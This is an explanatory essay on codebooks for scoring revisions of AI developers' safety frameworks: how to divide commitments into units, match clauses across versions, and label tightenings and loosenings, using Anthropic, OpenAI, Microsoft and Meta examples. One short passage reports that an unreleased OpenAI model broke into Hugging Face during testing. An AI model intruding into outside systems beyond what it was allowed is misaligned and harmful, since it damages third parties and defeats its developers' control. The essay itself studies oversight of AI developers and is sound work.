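# Codebooks for scoring changes between versions of AI safety frameworks

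## Safety frameworks, their revisions and the purpose of a codebook

An AI safety framework is a standing public document in which a developer explains how it will test its models for capabilities that could cause catastrophic harm, and what it will do if the tests find them. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish their own frameworks, and four more joined them later. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, tracks these frameworks. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve developers that had published one by December 2025.

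Developers often revise their safety frameworks, and a revision can change what a developer has promised. A codebook for revisions is a set of written rules for comparing two consecutive versions of one framework, known as a version pair. Coders follow the rules to split both texts into comparable parts, match the parts, and label each difference. A difference is a tightening if the commitment now requires more of the developer, a loosening if it requires less, and neutral if the requirement is unchanged.

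### What a framework contains

In most frameworks, the developer commits to applying stated protections if a model reaches a stated level of capability. METR identifies nine common elements, which fall roughly into capability thresholds, evaluations, required safeguards and governance.

A capability threshold describes what a model would have to be able to do before existing protections stop being enough. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds in three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical level. In biology, a model reaches High when it gives a novice with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical when it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or when it can run the whole engineering process through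 connected equipment without a person. Google DeepMind calls the thresholds in its Frontier Safety Framework Critical Capability Levels. DeepMind identifies the main paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then sets each level at the minimum capability a model would need to follow one of them. Replacing a single word in a threshold, such as "meaningful" or "novice", changes which models the rest of the document applies to.

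Evaluations test whether a model has crossed a threshold. Nine of the twelve frameworks in METR's review specify when or how often the developer will run them. Seven include an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities, since a test that fails to do so can make a dangerous model look safe. The schedule can change between versions. Anthropic (2026) reports on its revisions web page that it finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. In version 2.0 it lengthened the interval to six months, explaining that this would avoid rushed testing.

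The required safeguards include securing a model's weights (the learned numbers that a thief could copy to obtain the model) and limiting what users can do with a deployed system. OpenAI requires safeguards before deployment at the High level and also during development at the Critical level. For models that could help people with basic technical backgrounds make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic's protections include automated classifiers, access controls, bug bounties and security controls. The most drastic safeguard is to halt deployment or development. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine frameworks and for halting development in eight.

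Governance provisions set out who makes decisions and who checks them. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, the first Responsible Scaling Policy committed Anthropic to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer and to update the policy regularly. At OpenAI, an internal safety advisory group approves the threat models behind the thresholds.

Some statements in a framework do not bind the developer, and the proportion that do can change between versions. Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. The central table of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has one column for the company's own plans and another for industry-wide recommendations, which Anthropic states it cannot follow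 unilaterally. Version 3.0 also introduced Risk Reports, due every three to six months, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals Anthropic describes as public goals and "not hard commitments". A codebook therefore needs a definition of commitment that includes weak promises but excludes advice to others. The usual definition is a statement in which the developer binds itself to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may".

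### Versions and their dates

In *Silent Revision*, Louis Yiven Zhu (2026) of the Oxford Internet Institute collected every public version of the twelve developers' frameworks, along with whatever each developer published about its revisions. The corpus runs to July 2026, and Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of versions from it. Zhu wrote a codebook, used a language model to help apply it in the first round of coding, and then checked the doubtful and disputed cases against the texts.

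Seven developers had issued at least two labelled versions by the end of July 2026.

| Developer | Framework | Versions to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 1.0 (19 Sep 2023); 2.0 (15 Oct 2024); 2.1 (31 Mar 2025); 2.2 (14 May 2025); 3.0 (24 Feb 2026); 3.1 (2 Apr 2026); 3.2 (29 Apr 2026); 3.3 (26 May 2026); 3.4 (8 Jul 2026) |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Beta (18 Dec 2023); 2 (15 Apr 2025) |
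| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 1.0 (17 May 2024); 2.0 (4 Feb 2025); 3.0 (22 Sep 2025); 3.1 (17 Apr 2026) |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework; from December 2025, Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | Drafts (10 and 20 Feb 2025); 20 Aug 2025; 30 Dec 2025; 30 Jun 2026 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework; from April 2026, Advanced AI Scaling Framework | 1.1 (3 Feb 2025); 2 (7 Apr 2026) |
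| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | 1 (8 Feb 2025); second version (Feb 2026) |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | First version (17 Jun 2024); 2.0 (7 Jul 2026) |

Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA had one labelled version each.

OpenAI's row is likely to gain another version. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI announced a rewrite of the Preparedness Framework on 18 August 2026. One of its unreleased models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing, and another, Astra, looked close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra* that Astra met that threshold under the existing framework, and no version 3 has appeared since. OpenAI has meanwhile made a new form of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs. A comparison of framework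 versions will miss that rule unless OpenAI includes it in the next version.

Version 3.4 is still the latest confirmed text of Anthropic's framework, but its companion documents have continued to change. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company removed a completed red-teaming goal from the Roadmap on 19 October 2026. The other developers may have issued versions since July that the table lacks.

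Companion documents make it harder to decide which texts to compare. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices correspond to new legal requirements, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. When a developer has several documents, a sentence removed from one may still appear in another, which is called relocation.

The same version label can also refer to different texts. In March 2025, Meta replaced the file for version 1.1 with a changed text but kept the label. The new file omitted the words "most advanced" and "match or" from the passage that defines which models the framework covers. Zhu records such replacements as separate entries because two readers who downloaded "version 1.1" a month apart would have different documents.

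### How developers report their revisions

A revision account is the developer's published statement of what it changed. Zhu sorts the nineteen consecutive version pairs in the corpus by the form of their revision account. Five pairs have a redline, six have an itemised changelog, four have a narrative, and four have no account.

A redline is a marked-up copy that shows every textual difference between two versions. Anthropic published one with version 2.2 of its framework in May 2025. The revision changed a footnote about which attackers the ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections for model weights, must withstand. The earlier footnote explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state; the new one also excluded sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this "a minor revision". Readers can use the redline to find the change in seconds, but they still have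 to work out that the standard now covers fewer attackers.

OpenAI included a changelog with twelve numbered entries in an appendix to version 2 of the Preparedness Framework. A changelog spares readers from sifting through punctuation changes and reworded headings, but the developer chooses which changes to list.

Anthropic announced version 3.0, its largest rewrite, in a narrative blog post that set out "some of the thinking behind the changes" (Anthropic, 2026). The main argument, in the policy's introduction, is that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections. This explains why Anthropic loosened its unilateral promises, but readers still have to compare the two versions to find out which sentences changed. xAI has published no changelog, post or redline for any of its four revisions.

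Even a careful account of a revision reflects the developer's own judgement about what matters, so coders have to judge for themselves whether an edit changes the policy's substance. When Anthropic released version 3.1, it described two edits as clarifications that did not significantly change the substance. One concerned the threshold for automated AI research, which version 3.0 had set at the point where a model could compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic explained that it meant a doubling in the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities, not in researchers' productivity. The edit changed nothing for readers who had already understood the threshold that way, but those who had taken it to mean productivity would now see a threshold that is probably harder to reach, and so protections that start later.

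### Why compare clause by clause

Most published assessments score a framework as it stands on one date. METR's review records whether each element is present. Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues went further in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), grading twelve developers against 65 criteria. Such scores are useful for comparing developers but poor for tracking one developer over time, even if someone repeats the scoring after each revision. A criterion usually draws on several clauses, so its score may not change if one clause tightens while another loosens.

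A presence-or-absence score can also miss large changes. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic committed to pausing training if a model's capabilities reached a stated level before the matching security standard was in place. In version 3.0, it committed to delaying development as needed if it led the field and had clear evidence that no competitor would soon catch up. Both versions would probably get the same score because each contains a condition for halting development, even though the conditions are quite different.

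Some changes are visible only when the older text is compared with the newer one. The 2023 Preparedness Framework had a fourth category, persuasion, whose Critical threshold was content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act against their own beliefs or interests. OpenAI dropped the category in version 2, arguing that persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found that argument unconvincing. A coder can record that the framework now covers less without deciding who was right, because "loosening" describes what a commitment demands, not whether the change was wise.

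This kind of record-keeping uses content analysis, a method social scientists use to turn texts into data that other people can check. The researcher decides which pieces of text to count as units, writes rules for labelling them, has coders apply the rules, and measures how often coders working separately assign the same label. Zhu follows the standard textbook by Klaus Krippendorff and borrows from legal scholars who have coded judicial opinions similarly. Krippendorff considers the choice of unit the most influential decision in a content analysis, and the least visible in its results.

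A codebook's rules need to be specific enough for a stranger to apply. In Zhu's codebook, for instance, a sentence that defines a term or describes the general risk landscape is not a commitment, while "we test every model before release" counts as a strong one even though it contains no "must" or "will". Zhu revised the codebook after a first pass raised six questions, then froze it. Freezing the rules matters because a coder who can still change them may unknowingly do so in favour of the expected finding. Coding with written rules still requires plenty of judgement, but critics can identify and dispute the rule behind a label.

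### One clause from Microsoft's framework

In the first version of its Frontier Governance Framework, Microsoft wrote, "Every six months, we will have an explicit discussion" about how the framework may need to improve. In the February 2026 version, Microsoft changed "Every six months" to "At least every twelve months" and left the rest of the sentence the same.

A coder must first decide whether this sentence is one unit. It has one actor, one verb of commitment and one practice, so it makes sense to treat it as one commitment, with the interval as one of its terms. A coder who worked by section would judge it together with everything else Microsoft wrote there about governance, and might miss the difference. The coder must then find the sentence's counterpart, the passage in the later version that covers the same matter. Here the wording is nearly identical, so the counterpart is easy to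 identify. If Microsoft had rewritten the sentence or moved it to another document, the coder would have needed a rule for recognising it.

The edit replaces only a few words, but it is a material change because it alters what Microsoft has to do. The direction of the change depends on what conduct would satisfy each version. Holding the discussion every six months satisfies both, but holding it once a year satisfies only the later one. The new clause therefore demands less, and the change is labelled "loosening". The added "at least" does not affect the label, because the old wording already allowed Microsoft to meet more often.

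Microsoft listed the edit in its changelog as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows its signatories at most twelve months between framework assessments. A reader could learn from the changelog entry that the schedule had changed and why, but would have to compare the old and new sentences to see that the minimum number of discussions had halved.

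## Choosing what counts as one change

Microsoft's clause about framework discussions was easy to count because one edit changed one sentence containing one promise. Most revisions are harder to count. A developer may rewrite three promises in one sentence, or alter a promise by editing a definition several pages away. The codebook therefore must define the unit of analysis, the piece of text that receives one label, before coders label anything. Every percentage in the results is a share of those units, so two researchers who choose different units can get different results from the same pair of documents.

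### From a single edit to a whole document

The smallest candidate unit is the textual edit, a stretch of text that a comparison program marks as inserted, deleted or replaced. The program finds every change in the text, and two people who run it get the same list. But a corrected comma counts as much as a deleted promise. The total also depends on the program, which may split one rewritten passage into several edits if a few of the old words remain. Zhu rejected this unit because editorial changes would inflate the count.

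Sentences are easy to find and usually give the coder enough text to judge, but many sentences in a framework contain no promises and others contain several. Political scientists who code party manifestos had the same problem and adopted the quasi-sentence, a sentence or part of one that makes a single claim. Quasi-sentences keep separate claims apart, but coders will sometimes disagree about where one claim ends and the next begins.

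A commitment can be shorter or longer than a sentence, since its boundaries depend on what the developer has bound itself to do. It is the natural unit for asking whether a developer is now obliged to do more or less than before, but coders have to interpret the text before they can count anything. *Segmenting the Data*, a textbook chapter on coding verbal material, treats dividing a text and coding it as independent steps. With commitments the two steps overlap, because deciding whether a sentence binds the developer requires judging its content.

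Researchers can also start from their own questions instead of the developer's text. The unit is then a rubric criterion, such as one of the 65 on which Stelling and colleagues scored each developer. Because the questions are the same for every framework, a developer that writes in long lists gets no more weight than one that writes tersely. But a rubric misses changes to anything its designers did not ask about.

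The section is a convenient unit of change because headings mark its boundaries and readers navigate by them. But when each section gets one label, a tightening and a loosening in the same section can cancel out, as they can in a rubric score. The units also change when a developer merges or splits sections.

A single label for the whole document suits an overall verdict. GovAI gave such a verdict on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, concluding that on balance it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company will not follow. With a single label, a coder can give a serious change more weight than a trivial one, which a simple count does not allow. But a critic who disagrees with the verdict has no particular clause to check.

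### A rule for recognising commitments

Zhu chose the commitment as the unit of change. The codebook counts a sentence as a commitment if it meets two conditions. First, the grammatical subject must be the developer, referred to as "we", "our", the company's name or a named internal role. Second, the sentence must either contain a verb of commitment or describe a practice in the present tense. The verbs range from "must", "will" and "shall" through "intend", "aim" and "plan" to "may", "could" and "consider". Conditional promises ("if X, we will Y") also count.

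The rule excludes definitions, descriptions of the risk landscape, and statements about what other parties should do. In version 3.0, for instance, Anthropic recommends that "a frontier developer should make a strong argument" for safety, which is advice to the whole industry. Zhu also excludes reports of past evaluations, because a company that describes a test it ran last year has not promised to run it again.

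Because the rule relies on grammar, coders can apply it quickly and critics can check the result. Read literally, however, it would exclude many capability thresholds, which define a level of capability and usually have a model as their subject. Zhu codes thresholds anyway. One anchor case is a Google DeepMind threshold for models that have accelerated AI development. Another is the sentence "The safety case will be updated through red-teaming", whose subject is the safety case.

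Including these passages makes sense because a developer that moves a threshold changes when its protections apply. But a newcomer who followed the printed rule exactly would leave them out. The rule should also include any definition that a promise depends on, and any sentence in which the developer is clearly the one who must act.

### One paragraph, two counts

A coder who knows what a commitment is may still not know where one ends and the next begins. The governance section of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy has a six-sentence paragraph on noncompliance reporting, which explains how staff can report possible breaches of the policy. Suppose one coder gives each sentence at most one label and takes the rule about grammatical subjects literally, while another labels every separate thing that Anthropic commits to do.

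| Sentence, in brief | By sentence | By promise |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic will maintain a process for staff to report possible noncompliance | 1 | 1 |
| Staff will have more than one choice of recipient | 0 | 1 |
| Anthropic will investigate promptly, take corrective action if it substantiates the report, and document its findings | 1 | 3 |
| Anthropic will update its Board every quarter | 1 | 1 |
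| Anthropic will promptly tell the Board about substantiated reports that involve a material safety risk, and may tell the public | 1 | 2 |
| Anthropic will protect reporters from retaliation, and a Board member will receive any report about the Responsible Scaling Officer | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 10 |

Both coders' decisions are defensible. The first leaves out the sentence about recipients because its subject, "Staff", is hardly a named role. The second includes it because only Anthropic can give staff that choice.

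If Anthropic deleted the third sentence, the first coder would record one removal and the second would record three. The choice of unit can also affect the label. If Anthropic deleted only the words about telling the public, the first coder would record a weakened commitment, while the second would record a removed one.

The rules in Zhu's appendix define what counts as a commitment but don't give a general rule for dividing a compound one, and the coded units vary widely in size. One unit from version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy is a nine-word promise to delete model weights. Another is a four-sentence passage in which Anthropic promises not to train certain models without the required security, to monitor capabilities during training, to pause if necessary, and to prepare internal stakeholders for a pause. A coder who counted each promise separately would probably have split that passage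 into three or four units.

Zhu's reliability checks do not show how much this matters. The repeat coders worked from the original list of commitments, and the additional coders received a sample of units that Zhu had already drawn up. Their agreement is therefore evidence about the labels, but not about whether someone starting from the documents alone would have produced the same list.

### Version 3.0 to version 3.1

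The revision that produced Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) is small enough to follow from individual edits up to the whole document. Zhu counted 15 edits in Anthropic's redline. Six are editorial: a new version number and date, the changelog entry, one sentence that gives Anthropic a permission, and the insertions of the single words "with" and "standards", neither of which alters a promise.

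The other nine edits produce five material changes. Of the 61 commitments Zhu traced, 56 stayed the same, four became weaker and one was new.

Zhu's paper describes two of the five changes individually. The first is to feedback on Risk Reports, Anthropic's regular published assessments of its models. Under version 3.0, "separate internal reviewers" would provide this feedback. Version 3.1 drops the word "separate" and says that Anthropic will "solicit comprehensive internal feedback". The second change is to which unreleased models a Risk Report must cover. Under version 3.0, an internal model qualified if it posed significant risks beyond those of Anthropic's public models. Under version 3.1, the comparison is with any model covered by an earlier Risk Report, which can include internal models.

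The remaining three are probably the new test for automated AI research, the matching definition of a "highly capable" model, and a statement that Anthropic would "strongly consider pausing" in situations its commitments do not cover. Nine edits can amount to five changes because a single change can take several edits. For the research test, Anthropic rewrote a passage in its main table and added a footnote to explain it.

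The same revision looks large or small depending on the unit:

| Unit | Changed between 3.0 and 3.1 |
|---|---|
| Textual edit | 15 edits |
| Commitment | 5 of 61 |
| Numbered section or appendix, counting material changes only | 3 of 6 |
| Whole document | 1 of 1 |

About 8% of the policy changed when counted by commitment, but half of it changed when counted by section, because the changes fall in Section 1, Section 3 and Appendix A. Anthropic listed two clarifications and some smaller edits on its web page, but in the policy's changelog it listed three points and acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the research threshold.

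Even the figure of five depends on what counts as one change. In version 3.0, Anthropic wrote out the test for automated research twice, in the table of thresholds and in the definition of "highly capable". In version 3.1, the definition refers back to the table instead. Zhu seems to have counted the two passages as separate changes, but another coder could reasonably treat them as one and get a total of four.

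A different coder could count six. Zhu set aside one permissive sentence as editorial, which appears to be "We may also use this feedback to improve or refine the report itself". Its subject is "we" and its verb is "may", so it meets the inclusion rule as written. It could fairly be read as part of the existing commitment on feedback, but that reading again needs a rule about boundaries.

A new definition can change when a promise applies, even if the promise's own wording stays the same. Anthropic's new definition of "highly capable" affects three promises in this way: one about external review of Risk Reports and two about delaying development in response to what competitors do. A codebook can count the definition once or count every promise that depends on it, but it has to do so consistently. Counting the definition once keeps the total closer to the number of edits the developer made,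 while counting the dependent promises better reflects the effect of those edits.

### How the unit moves the headline figure

Zhu's main result is the share of material changes that a reader could not identify from the developer's own account. Under the stricter of two readings, a change counts as missing if the account does not convey what changed or in which direction, even if it mentions the general subject. Across eight version pairs, 252 of 392 changes (64%) were missing.

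Zhu then recounted by section. The 392 changes fell into 170 sections, and Zhu counted a section as announced if the developer had announced at least one change in it. This lowered the missing share to 0.49 (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.57).

That rule is generous to developers, since one announced change keeps a section from counting as missing even if every other change in it is unannounced. Zhu therefore tried a majority rule, under which a section counts as missing only if more than half of its changes are missing. The share rose from 0.49 to 0.58. Both recounts used the same 170 sections, so the difference comes entirely from the method of combining labels. A study that reports results by section should state that method as prominently as the unit.

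Which of the three figures to use depends on what the reader wants to know. The commitment figure suits someone who relies on a particular promise and wants to know whether the developer would have told them about a change to it. The section figure of 0.49 suits someone who uses the account to decide which parts of a framework to reread. Developers left a large part of their revisions unidentified on either count, but the share is nearly two-thirds when counted by commitment and about half when counted by section, so the choice of unit strongly affects the impression a reader gets.

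Commitments have their own weakness as units, because each has the same weight and the total therefore depends on how a coder divides the text. If a coder treats a three-part clause as one commitment, a change to all of it adds one to the total. If the coder splits it into three, the same change adds three, and the clause has triple the weight in every percentage calculated from the data.

In a small sample, a single decision to split a change can alter the result, as Microsoft's 2026 revision shows. Zhu found 21 material changes, and Microsoft's account failed to identify 18 of them, a share of 0.86. If Zhu had split one of the three announced changes into three announced parts, the share would have fallen to 18 of 23, or 0.78. Splitting one of the unannounced changes into three unannounced parts would have raised it to 20 of 23, or 0.87.

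Zhu warns that splitting mechanically raises the missing share when developers describe their changes by theme. If a changelog says that security procedures were revised, without saying whether they became stricter or looser, each security commitment that changed counts as missing, so splitting those commitments more finely adds missing changes. But the warning does not apply to a line saying that the developer had relaxed its security procedures. Under Zhu's rules, every loosening of those procedures would count as announced, so finer splitting would lower the share.

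Drafting style also affects how much each revision counts in the pooled result. Anthropic's two revisions supply 165 of the 392 changes (42%), partly because its policy contains many separate promises. This large share made little difference to the pooled result, which is close to the 0.66 obtained by averaging the eight pairs' rates so that each revision has equal weight.

### The dispute over party manifestos

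Political scientists have argued about units for much longer, and with far more text. The Manifesto Project measures what parties emphasise in their election programmes. A trained coder divides each programme into quasi-sentences and gives each one a code from a list of 56 policy categories. A party's emphasis on a topic is the share of its quasi-sentences with that topic's code, so how the coder divides the text directly affects the measurement.

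The divisions are debatable. One sentence in the Australian National Party's 2001 manifesto speaks of "production sustainability and its matching twin, environmental sustainability". The project's coder treated it as a single claim about the environment, but it could equally have been two claims, one about productivity and one about the environment. Such cases are not rare. A training text from a related project on European elections has 83 ordinary sentences but 112 quasi-sentences in the official answer.

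*A natural sentences approach to the computer coding of party manifestos* (2003) proposed a method for coding manifestos by computer with ordinary, or "natural", sentences as the units. Däubler, Benoit and colleagues directly tested whether natural sentences could replace quasi-sentences in *Natural Sentences as Valid Units for Coded Political Texts* (2012). They took manifestos that the project's coders had already divided into a total of 8,481 quasi-sentences and coded by hand. For each quasi-sentence, they recorded its code and the natural sentence that contained it, so they could compare the two units on the same texts.

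The comparison needed a definition of "sentence" that left nothing to judgement. Benoit, Daubler and colleagues (2011), in *Coding Instructions and Dataset Description from Manifesto Text Unitization Study*, ended a sentence at a full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or semicolon, but not at a colon. They counted each bullet point as a separate sentence, but not the words introducing the list. Similar rules would work well for safety frameworks, which contain many bulleted promises.

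Däubler and colleagues concluded that natural sentences are valid units. Coders can identify them reliably, and using them instead of quasi-sentences, which require more judgement, caused no measurable loss in the estimates of what parties emphasised. Even so, *Strategies for political-statement segmentation* (2025) reports that the Manifesto Project's practice of dividing texts into quasi-sentences still prevails.

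The result supports using simple units, but it applies only partly to framework revisions. Däubler and colleagues assumed that researchers care about totals for a whole text, not about any particular unit. That may be reasonable for someone estimating what share of changes were loosenings, although Zhu's recount tested sections, not sentences. The assumption fails for someone who wants to know whether Anthropic still promises to tell its Board about a serious breach. Manifesto coding also measures emphasis, while framework coding has to track obligations. Two claims in one manifesto sentence often belong to the same topic, so merging them loses little, but a developer can tighten one promise in a sentence while loosening the other.

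A codebook can use commitments as its unit and still keep much of the reliability of counting sentences. Benoit and colleagues recorded which sentence and paragraph each quasi-sentence belonged to, so their data can be regrouped by sentence or paragraph. Coders of frameworks could number the sentences by a mechanical rule, then attach each commitment to its sentence and section. They would still need a rule for compound promises. A workable one is to split a promise whenever the developer could keep one part while breaking another. For example, Anthropic could investigate a report but fail to document it, so investigating and documenting would be separate commitments. The noncompliance paragraph contains ten commitments by that test. A critic who thinks this is too fine can regroup them by sentence and see whether the result changes.

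## Matching clauses when sections are renamed, merged or moved

After listing the commitments in the earlier version, the coder has to find out what happened to each one. A commitment can stay in place, move to another section, merge with a neighbouring one, move to a companion document or disappear. The coder has to settle this before judging whether the commitment became stricter or looser. A coder who overlooks a clause that only moved will record one removal and one addition, even though the commitment itself is unchanged.

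### What a line-by-line comparison does with a moved clause

A standard comparison program looks for the longest series of lines that both files contain in the same order. It treats those lines as unchanged, then marks the remaining lines in the old file as deletions and those in the new file as insertions.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model text for a hypothetical developer, had six headings in its part on risk assessment in August 2025, with "Timing" last. In November, METR moved "Timing" to first place and left the other five in their old order. The program can only pair lines that appear in the same order in both versions, so pairing "Timing" with itself would mean giving up the other five pairs. It keeps those five and marks "Timing" as deleted at the end and inserted at the start.

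METR also numbered its headings in November, so "Risk analysis" became "1.4. Risk analysis". A program that compares whole lines no longer matches any of the six headings.

Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy causes the same problem. The item on policy changes comes before the item on a yearly third-party review in version 2.2 and after it in version 3.0. A line-by-line comparison can match at most one of the two items, even though Anthropic preserved the main promise about the review almost word for word. A coder who copied the output might record that Anthropic had both dropped outside reviews, which counts as a loosening, and introduced them. Some programs can flag blocks of text that moved unchanged, but developers who reorganise a framework usually reword it too.

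### Matching by structure and by wording

In the 1990s, database researchers developed comparison methods that can recognise a move. These methods treat a document as a tree that branches into sections, then paragraphs, then sentences. The program first matches parts of the old tree to parts of the new one, then finds a minimal set of operations that turns the old tree into the new one. The basic operations are inserting, deleting, updating and moving, and some programs add copying. A move takes a whole branch, so METR's "Timing" section would count as one move.

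Working out the operations is mechanical, but deciding which parts correspond is easy only when each part has a permanent identifier. Section numbers can serve as identifiers in small revisions, but they are misleading in rewrites. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has the same numbered sections as version 3.0. Between versions 2.2 and 3.0, however, the subject of Section 3.1 changed from preliminary assessments of models to the scope and timing of Risk Reports.

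Without identifiers, the program has to compare the text, and repeated text makes matches ambiguous. In version 2.2, Anthropic used the same sentence about third-party environments in both its deployment standard and its security standard. If a revision kept only one copy, the wording alone would not show which one it was.

News researchers face a similar problem, because outlets often rewrite articles after publication. *NewsEdits* (2021) monitored the web addresses of articles and downloaded each new version. It matched sentences between versions, then compared the matched sentences word by word.

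The same approach can help with frameworks. A program scores every old sentence against every new one, for instance by the share of words they have in common, and proposes the best-scoring pairs. Microsoft's two sentences about framework discussions share 17 of their 21 distinct words, so almost any such method would pair them.

In a news article, moving a sentence raises or lowers its importance, and moves are rare, according to the annotation instructions in *NewsEdits* (2022). In safety frameworks, moves are common and usually harmless, since a promise in Section 7 binds the developer as much as one in Section 4. The exception is a promise moved somewhere with less force, such as a section of recommendations.

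Similarity scores fail when a developer replaces one mechanism with another. Anthropic's old trigger for a full model assessment and its new schedule for Risk Reports share almost no words, yet Zhu treats them as counterparts. Software can propose matches, but coders need a rule based on meaning to accept or reject them.

### Same category, same object

Zhu defines a counterpart as the passage in the later version that governs the same category and the same object. The category is one of the codebook's nine kinds of promise. Six concern evidence about risk: what the developer evaluates, what triggers an evaluation or counts as crossing a threshold, how the evaluation works, which outsiders take part, what the developer discloses, and what it must do in response to a result. The other three are governance, security and mitigation. Zhu does not define the object, but it is evidently what the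 promise is about, such as security audits or the Responsible Scaling Officer.

Coders need both tests. In version 3.0, Anthropic promises to publish Risk Reports and, in some circumstances, to have outsiders review them. The two promises share an object, but only the first is about disclosure, so only the first can match an older promise to publish evaluation results. The promises about employee agreements and policy changes are both about governance, but they have different objects, so they do not match. Renumbering, rewording or moving a passage within the framework does not break a match.

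In practice, the rule leads to a procedure that runs in both directions:

1. Take a commitment from the old list and note its category and object.
2. Search the whole of the later version for a passage that shares both, not just the section with the most similar heading.
3. If the only match is in a non-binding recommendations section or a companion document, record a relocation.
4. If there is no match anywhere, record a removal.
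5. After tracing the whole old list, read the later version from the beginning and record an addition for every commitment that has no antecedent.

The reverse scan in the last step is essential because a coder working only from the old list cannot find new clauses. In Meta's 2026 revision, 57 of the 81 material changes were additions, and a forward trace alone would have missed all of them. The scan also helps check the forward trace, since an apparent addition may be the missed counterpart of an apparent removal in the same category. It is therefore worth comparing the lists of additions and removals before finalising either.

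A clause can match one in an earlier version even if the developer calls it new. In version 3.0, Anthropic introduced Risk Reports as "another new requirement", but version 2.2 already required it to write Capability Reports on what a model could do and Safeguards Reports on its protections, and to publish summaries of both. The Frontier Safety Roadmap is harder to match. Anthropic also calls it new, but in version 2.2 it had promised to publish its plans for future safeguards. The category and the object both seem to match, although the older promise did not require Anthropic to set goals and report on whether it met them.

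### Correlation and disposition tables

Legislative drafters have long recorded where each provision goes when laws are reorganized. When the European Union recasts a directive, it replaces the old text and its amendments with a single new text, usually with a correlation table in an annex. The table, as in the 2018 recast of the Renewable Energy Directive, lists each old provision beside its place in the new directive, with a dash if it has no equivalent. In the United States, the Office of the Law Revision Counsel publishes disposition tables when statutes move into a new title of the United States Code. These tables list the new number of each old section or show that it has none.

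These tables record only where each provision is located. A recast directive can contain substantive amendments, so two articles in the same row may impose different duties. The format therefore suits the matching stage of a codebook, which comes before any judgement about the direction of a change. The main difference is that legislative drafters know where they put each provision, while coders of frameworks have to work it out.

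A short table for versions 2.2 and 3.0 of Anthropic's policy could look like this:

| Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 or companion | Match |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1, item 6: employee agreements | Section 4, item 4 | One to one, identical wording |
| 3.3: Capability Reports; 4.3: Safeguards Reports | Section 3: Risk Reports | Many to one |
| 7.2, item 4: third-party and internal compliance reviews | Section 4, items 5 and 6 | One to many |
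| 4.2, item 3: security audits | Frontier Compliance Framework, section 3 | Relocation |
| Section 2: list of capabilities that need investigation | — | Removal |
| — | Appendix A: effort to match a competitor's better safeguard | Addition |

In a many-to-one match, each old commitment should keep its own row and get its own label. The coder compares the old Capability Report commitment with what Anthropic now promises to report about capabilities, and the old Safeguards Report commitment with what the company now promises to report about protections. Anthropic may have loosened one promise and left the other unchanged, and a single label for the merged passage would hide that.

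In a one-to-many match, the coder compares the old commitment with all the new passages taken together. For example, a single item in version 2.2 contained both the yearly third-party compliance review and more frequent internal reviews, while version 3.0 has a separate item for each. A coder who found only the item on third-party reviews would wrongly conclude that Anthropic had dropped the internal ones, then find them in the reverse scan and record an addition. If the coder had already split the old item into two commitments, because Anthropic could keep one and break the other, each would match a single new item. Smaller units make matching easier, but some matches are still not one-to-one. A footnote in version 2.2 also promised regular reviews of compliance, so the new item on internal reviews has two predecessors.

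How to code the row for the removed list depends on how the coder defines the object of the promise. Anthropic had promised to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, and the list had one entry, cyber operations. Zhu codes the promise as removed because no such list appears in version 3.0. But Anthropic describes its Frontier Compliance Framework as covering how it assesses and mitigates "cyber offense", so the promise may partly survive in that framework if its object is the assessment of cyber capabilities rather than the list itself. The codebook should tell coders to name the object before they search, so that they do not adjust it to fit what they find.

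### Three disputed matches

Zhu's appendix prints the texts and coding notes for several disputed cases. In four of them, Zhu first recorded a clause as removed and later accepted a counterpart in the newer version. One concerns Naver's schedule for evaluating its models. The other three, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, are more open to dispute.

The security audits in the table are the clearest example of relocation. In version 2.2, Anthropic committed to developing plans to audit its security programme and share the findings with management. It expected this to include independent validation of its threat modelling, an audit of a sample of controls, and periodic tests by well-known experts in simulated attacks. Version 3.0 has none of this detail, but the July 2026 version of the Frontier Compliance Framework states that security controls are "regularly tested and independently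 reviewed" and mentions penetration testing and third-party risk assessments. Zhu changed the label from removed to relocated after this passage turned up in all three repeat codings.

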